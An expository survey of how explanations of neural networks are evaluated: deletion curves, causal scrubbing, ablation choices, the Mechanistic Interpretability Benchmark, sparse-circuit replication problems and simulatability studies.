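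The text between the first word and the continuation was identical, so it could not account for the difference. The most sensitive 10% of positions accounted for 69% to 82% of the first word's influence on later predictions. Blocking attention to the first word at the sensitive positions shrank the difference in length between "First" and "Okay" by 51% to 96%. Blocking it at every third position had a smaller effect, although it affected more positions. The model therefore seems to keep attending to its first word, like the transformer that attends to the earlier pulse, instead of relying only on what it has written since.

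## Tests of explanations, by benchmark and by human prediction

Most benchmarks test an explanation by changing the factors it names, or the ones it leaves out, and measuring the model's output. For example, a tester can delete a sentence from a chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Other tests measure whether the explanation helps a person predict what the model will do.

### Deletion, sufficiency and necessity

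To plot a deletion curve, researchers start with the full input, remove factors in order of their scores, highest first, and record the output after each removal. A good ranking should make the output fall early, so the area under the curve should be small. For an insertion curve, they start from the baseline and add factors in the same order, so the area should be large. If an explanation names a set of factors without ranking them, researchers can test whether the set is sufficient by keeping only those factors, and whether it is necessary by removing them.

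Suppose a model's output is 0.8 if at least one of a and b is present, plus 0.2 if c is present. With all three present, the output is 1, and the Shapley values of a, b and c are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

| Factors named | Output after removing them (lower is better) | Output with only them kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.8 |
| c | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| a and b | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| a and c | 0.8 | 1 |

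Removing a doesn't change the output, because b is enough. Removing c, the least important factor, lowers the output by 0.2. An explanation that correctly names a as a top factor therefore scores worse on necessity than one that names c. A full deletion curve, where a smaller area is better, corrects this: the area is 0.57 for the order a, b, c and 0.70 for c, a, b. But it does so only once both a and b have been deleted. With ten interchangeable copies, the output would not change until the tenth was deleted.

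The best pair also depends on the test. The pair a and c scores best on sufficiency, though it omits the backup, and the pair a and b scores best on necessity. A test of circuit completeness would show that the backup is missing.

The same reversal occurs in GPT-2 small. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of removing heads from the indirect-object circuit. Removing the name movers had an effect of 0.14 and removing their backups had an effect of 0.74, so the backups looked more important. The researchers then limited how much the rest of the network could compensate by holding varying sets of later heads at their normal outputs, and the effects became 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

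### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests hypotheses about what each part of a network computes. Each hypothesis specifies which property of the input matters to each activation. The tester replaces the activation with one from a random input that shares this property but may differ in every other way. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. An interchange intervention instead changes a variable that matters under the hypothesis and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

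Suppose a network computes a OR b, with all four inputs equally likely. To test the false hypothesis that only a matters, the tester keeps a and redraws b. When a is 1, the output stays at 1. When a is 0, the output equals the new b, which matches the old one half the time. The network therefore keeps its output in 75% of cases, compared with 100% for the correct hypothesis.

The result depends on the test data. If a and b agree on 98% of inputs, the false hypothesis preserves the output about 98% of the time. Scrubbing also penalises explanations for omissions but not for length. It therefore can't reject the hypothesis that every detail of the input matters everywhere, because that hypothesis leaves nothing to scramble.

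### Inputs and activations unlike the training data

A photograph with a grey block in the middle, or a sentence with half its words missing, is unlike anything in the model's training data. If the output drops, the model may have lost important information or may be reacting to a strange input. Setting activations to zero causes the same problem inside the network.

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from every image in a dataset, then training a new model on what is left. Because the new model is trained on the altered images, their unfamiliarity cannot explain a loss of accuracy. Many popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking. But the new model may use information that the original model ignored. If inputs a and b are interchangeable and a is removed, the new model will learn to use b. Retraining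 therefore shows more about what the data contain than about how the original model worked.

For internal activations, researchers mostly look for less disruptive replacements. They use averages, activations from a contrasting prompt (resampling), or constants trained to keep the outputs close to the full model's (optimal ablation). *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) retested the 26-head indirect-object circuit and reports that it kept 96% of GPT-2's preference for the right name with averages, 91% with trained constants and 64% with resampling. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the replacement method as well as the circuit. Trained constants may also inflate the score, since they can supply part of the answer themselves.

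### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Aaron Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 so that researchers could compare methods on the same tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its two tracks. In circuit localization, researchers try to find the components or connections behind a behaviour. In causal variable localization, they try to find where in the activations a model stores a given variable, such as the country a city is in.

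The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Both tracks use indirect-object identification, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions from ARC. The second track adds RAVEL, a set of questions about cities. The benchmark includes a model on a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right.

The circuit track uses this measure of faithfulness:

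f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the difference between the logits of the right answer and the contrasting one, C is the circuit, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. Entrants submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of f against size, so higher is better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better. CPR is best for circuits that do the task well, while CMD is best for circuits that do it exactly as well as the full network.

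The following scores are for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. EAP-IG is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients.

| Method | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| EAP, average activations as replacements | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| EAP, activations from a contrasting prompt | 0.03 | 1.20 |
| EAP-IG on the inputs | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| Filtering out edges with unstable signs | 0.02 | 1.89 |
| Combination of four methods | 0.03 | 2.43 |

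The last two rows are entries to a 2025 competition based on the benchmark. The two columns must come from different circuits, since no series of circuits could average 2.43 times the model's performance and also stay within 0.03 of it. Among the original baselines, EAP-IG on the inputs had or tied for the best CPR on seven of eleven model-task combinations. In the competition, the combined method did best on CPR and the filtering method did best on CMD. Arad and colleagues saw no clear winner, and many entrants submitted results for only a few combinations.

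The learned scores of Arora and colleagues ranked first on the leaderboard in September 2026, with a CPR 46% to 343% higher than the runner-up's, depending on the model and task. Arora and colleagues noted that large circuits dominate CPR. A random ranking gets about 0.25 only because f must reach 1 when the circuit includes everything.

In October, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that most of this method's CPR advantage came from overshoot, meaning values of f above 1. They compared its released circuits with those from their own method, JuntaLearner, which learns the sets of components that do the most damage when removed together. On the sum of 1 − CMD over twelve combinations, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 out of a possible 12 and the leaderboard leader scored 1.0. The leader's circuits recovered the behaviour at smaller sizes, which is a real advantage, but a reader who wants to know how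 the model works would prefer JuntaLearner's circuits.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose two further measures. "Kill" is the share of the behaviour lost when the circuit is removed. "Net" is Kill minus the average damage that the same removal does to other tasks. The next table shows these scores averaged over fifteen combinations of model and task, with extra weight on small circuits.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
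|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Learned scores of Arora and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

On Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks but had a negative net score on three, so removing its heads hurt the other tasks more than the intended one. Patching single heads did almost as well as JuntaLearner, which suggests that interactions between heads change these rankings less than one might expect. (On Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner was still much faster, at about 15 minutes against 97.)

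The ranking of methods can also reverse when circuits have to be small. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared EAP-IG with ACDC, the greedy search, using circuits with equal numbers of edges. In the four largest of its five models, EAP-IG circuits kept only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits kept 79% to 99%.

In the causal variable track, the score is interchange intervention accuracy. For the country of a city in Llama, the average scores over layers were 58% for distributed alignment search, 53% for selecting from the model's ordinary coordinates, and 50% for selecting from sparse autoencoder features, which were meant to improve on those coordinates. Two nonlinear methods from the 2025 competition reached 70%. Arad and colleagues want more checks before trusting that result, because a nonlinear map can find variables that the model does not use.

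### Circuits that do not make the model's mistakes

An average score can also hide which answers a circuit reproduces. Zhang and colleagues checked whether circuits for the indirect-object task give the same answers as GPT-2 small when it is wrong. When they used average activations as replacements, the circuit found by hand and three found automatically matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors.

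GPT-2 made only 225 errors on one indirect-object test set of 26,000 prompts, so a circuit that never failed would agree with it more than 99% of the time. But the rarity of errors doesn't fully explain why circuits match wrong answers less often than right ones. On the harder ARC questions, 38% of the examples used to find Gemma's circuits were errors, and a circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80% of the right answers but only 54% of the wrong ones. Some of this gap arises because wrong answers tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance can flip. On the indirect-object task, a gap remained when the researchers compared right and wrong answers that were equally close.

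They then searched for components missing from the hand-found circuit. Adding 63 pairs of a head and a token position raised the share of the model's errors that it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. This worked better than adding random heads or just shifting the output towards the repeated name. The hand-found circuit had covered the usual case but omitted heads that help produce the errors. In one case, the added heads changed where a name mover attended, so that it copied "Courtney" instead of "Sara".

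### Readable circuits from weight-sparse models

Another way to get a short explanation is to train the network to have one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers trained transformers with most weights set to zero, then pruned them to find the circuit for each of several narrow tasks. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* gives the example of a model that closes a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark. Its circuit stores which kind opened the string and repeats it. The original paper describes its circuits as rigorously validated and easier to understand than any earlier ones.

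A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated the main results on models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model with the same task loss, and the circuits looked interpretable. On the third, only two of the sparse models did. The replication then tested whether the circuits matched what the models had been doing before pruning, and found four problems:

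- Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task. The model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes gave over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for a similar loss on the real task of choosing "he" or "she".
- A circuit for the real task lacked an important attention pattern. In the full model, one head attends strongly to the name. In the circuit, it attends equally to every token and works only because the remaining value nodes respond to little besides names.
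- Some nodes changed roles. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original.
- Circuits often failed on new prompts. The task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and the pruning examples always paired a man with a woman. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both names had the same gender, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs gave it almost none.

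The last failure is the most damaging because the circuit incorrectly predicts the model's behaviour as well as misdescribing its mechanism. Pruning selects for any small set of nodes that performs the task, whether or not the model uses those nodes that way.

The replication set removed nodes to zero, while the original work set them to averages. The replication's author concedes that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. The author criticizes only the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. One researcher who had seen similar problems with other pruned graphs recommended random or adversarial removals, as in the weight decomposition of Bushnaq and colleagues, to make it harder for a circuit to depend on removals that happen to cancel.

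*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a follow-up presented at ICML 2026, tests whether people can understand individual weights across the full training data. That would avoid choosing a circuit to fit one narrow task.

### Whether explanations help people predict a model

An explanation can match the model and still be of little use to a reader. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two tests of simulatability, the ability to predict a model's outputs. In forward simulation, someone predicts the output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed input.

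In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal asked trained participants to predict the outputs of text and tabular classifiers before and after seeing explanations. Across more than 2,100 predictions, most of the five kinds of explanation tested made no clear difference to accuracy. LIME raised participants' accuracy on tabular data by about 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20, but had no detectable effect on their accuracy on text. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them.

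In a larger 2022 study with 1,150 online participants, Julien Colin and colleagues tested several methods that highlight the important parts of an image. Some helped people notice that a classifier was using the background to tell huskies from wolves, and others helped them learn how a classifier told leaves apart. None helped people predict a classifier's mistakes on ordinary photographs. Scores on automated faithfulness tests poorly predicted which methods would help. Highlighting a region shows where the important information is, but not which property of the region mattered.

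Human studies are slow and expensive, so many recent studies use a language model in place of the human reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model to predict the outputs of the model being explained, adds the highest-scoring parts of each input as hints, and measures how much the hints help. The hints come only from the input because a written explanation could give away the answer.

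That risk complicates comparisons between kinds of explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cites experiments in which a model's written reasoning helped simulators much more than feature attributions expressed in words. The reasoning may describe the model better, or it may reveal more about the answer. The paper also warns that language models can bypass the explanations. For example, a capable simulator might solve the problem itself and assume that the other model gets the same answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses human readers as well as language models and compares their predictions with and without explanations.

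Short lists of factors are at a particular disadvantage in counterfactual tests, because two factors can get the same scores whether the model requires both (AND) or either one (OR). If a classifier sends a customer's message to the refunds department and the explanation gives ½ each to "broken" and "refund", a reader can only guess whether the message would still go there without "broken". Showing the reader the classifier's output with "broken" deleted would answer the question.
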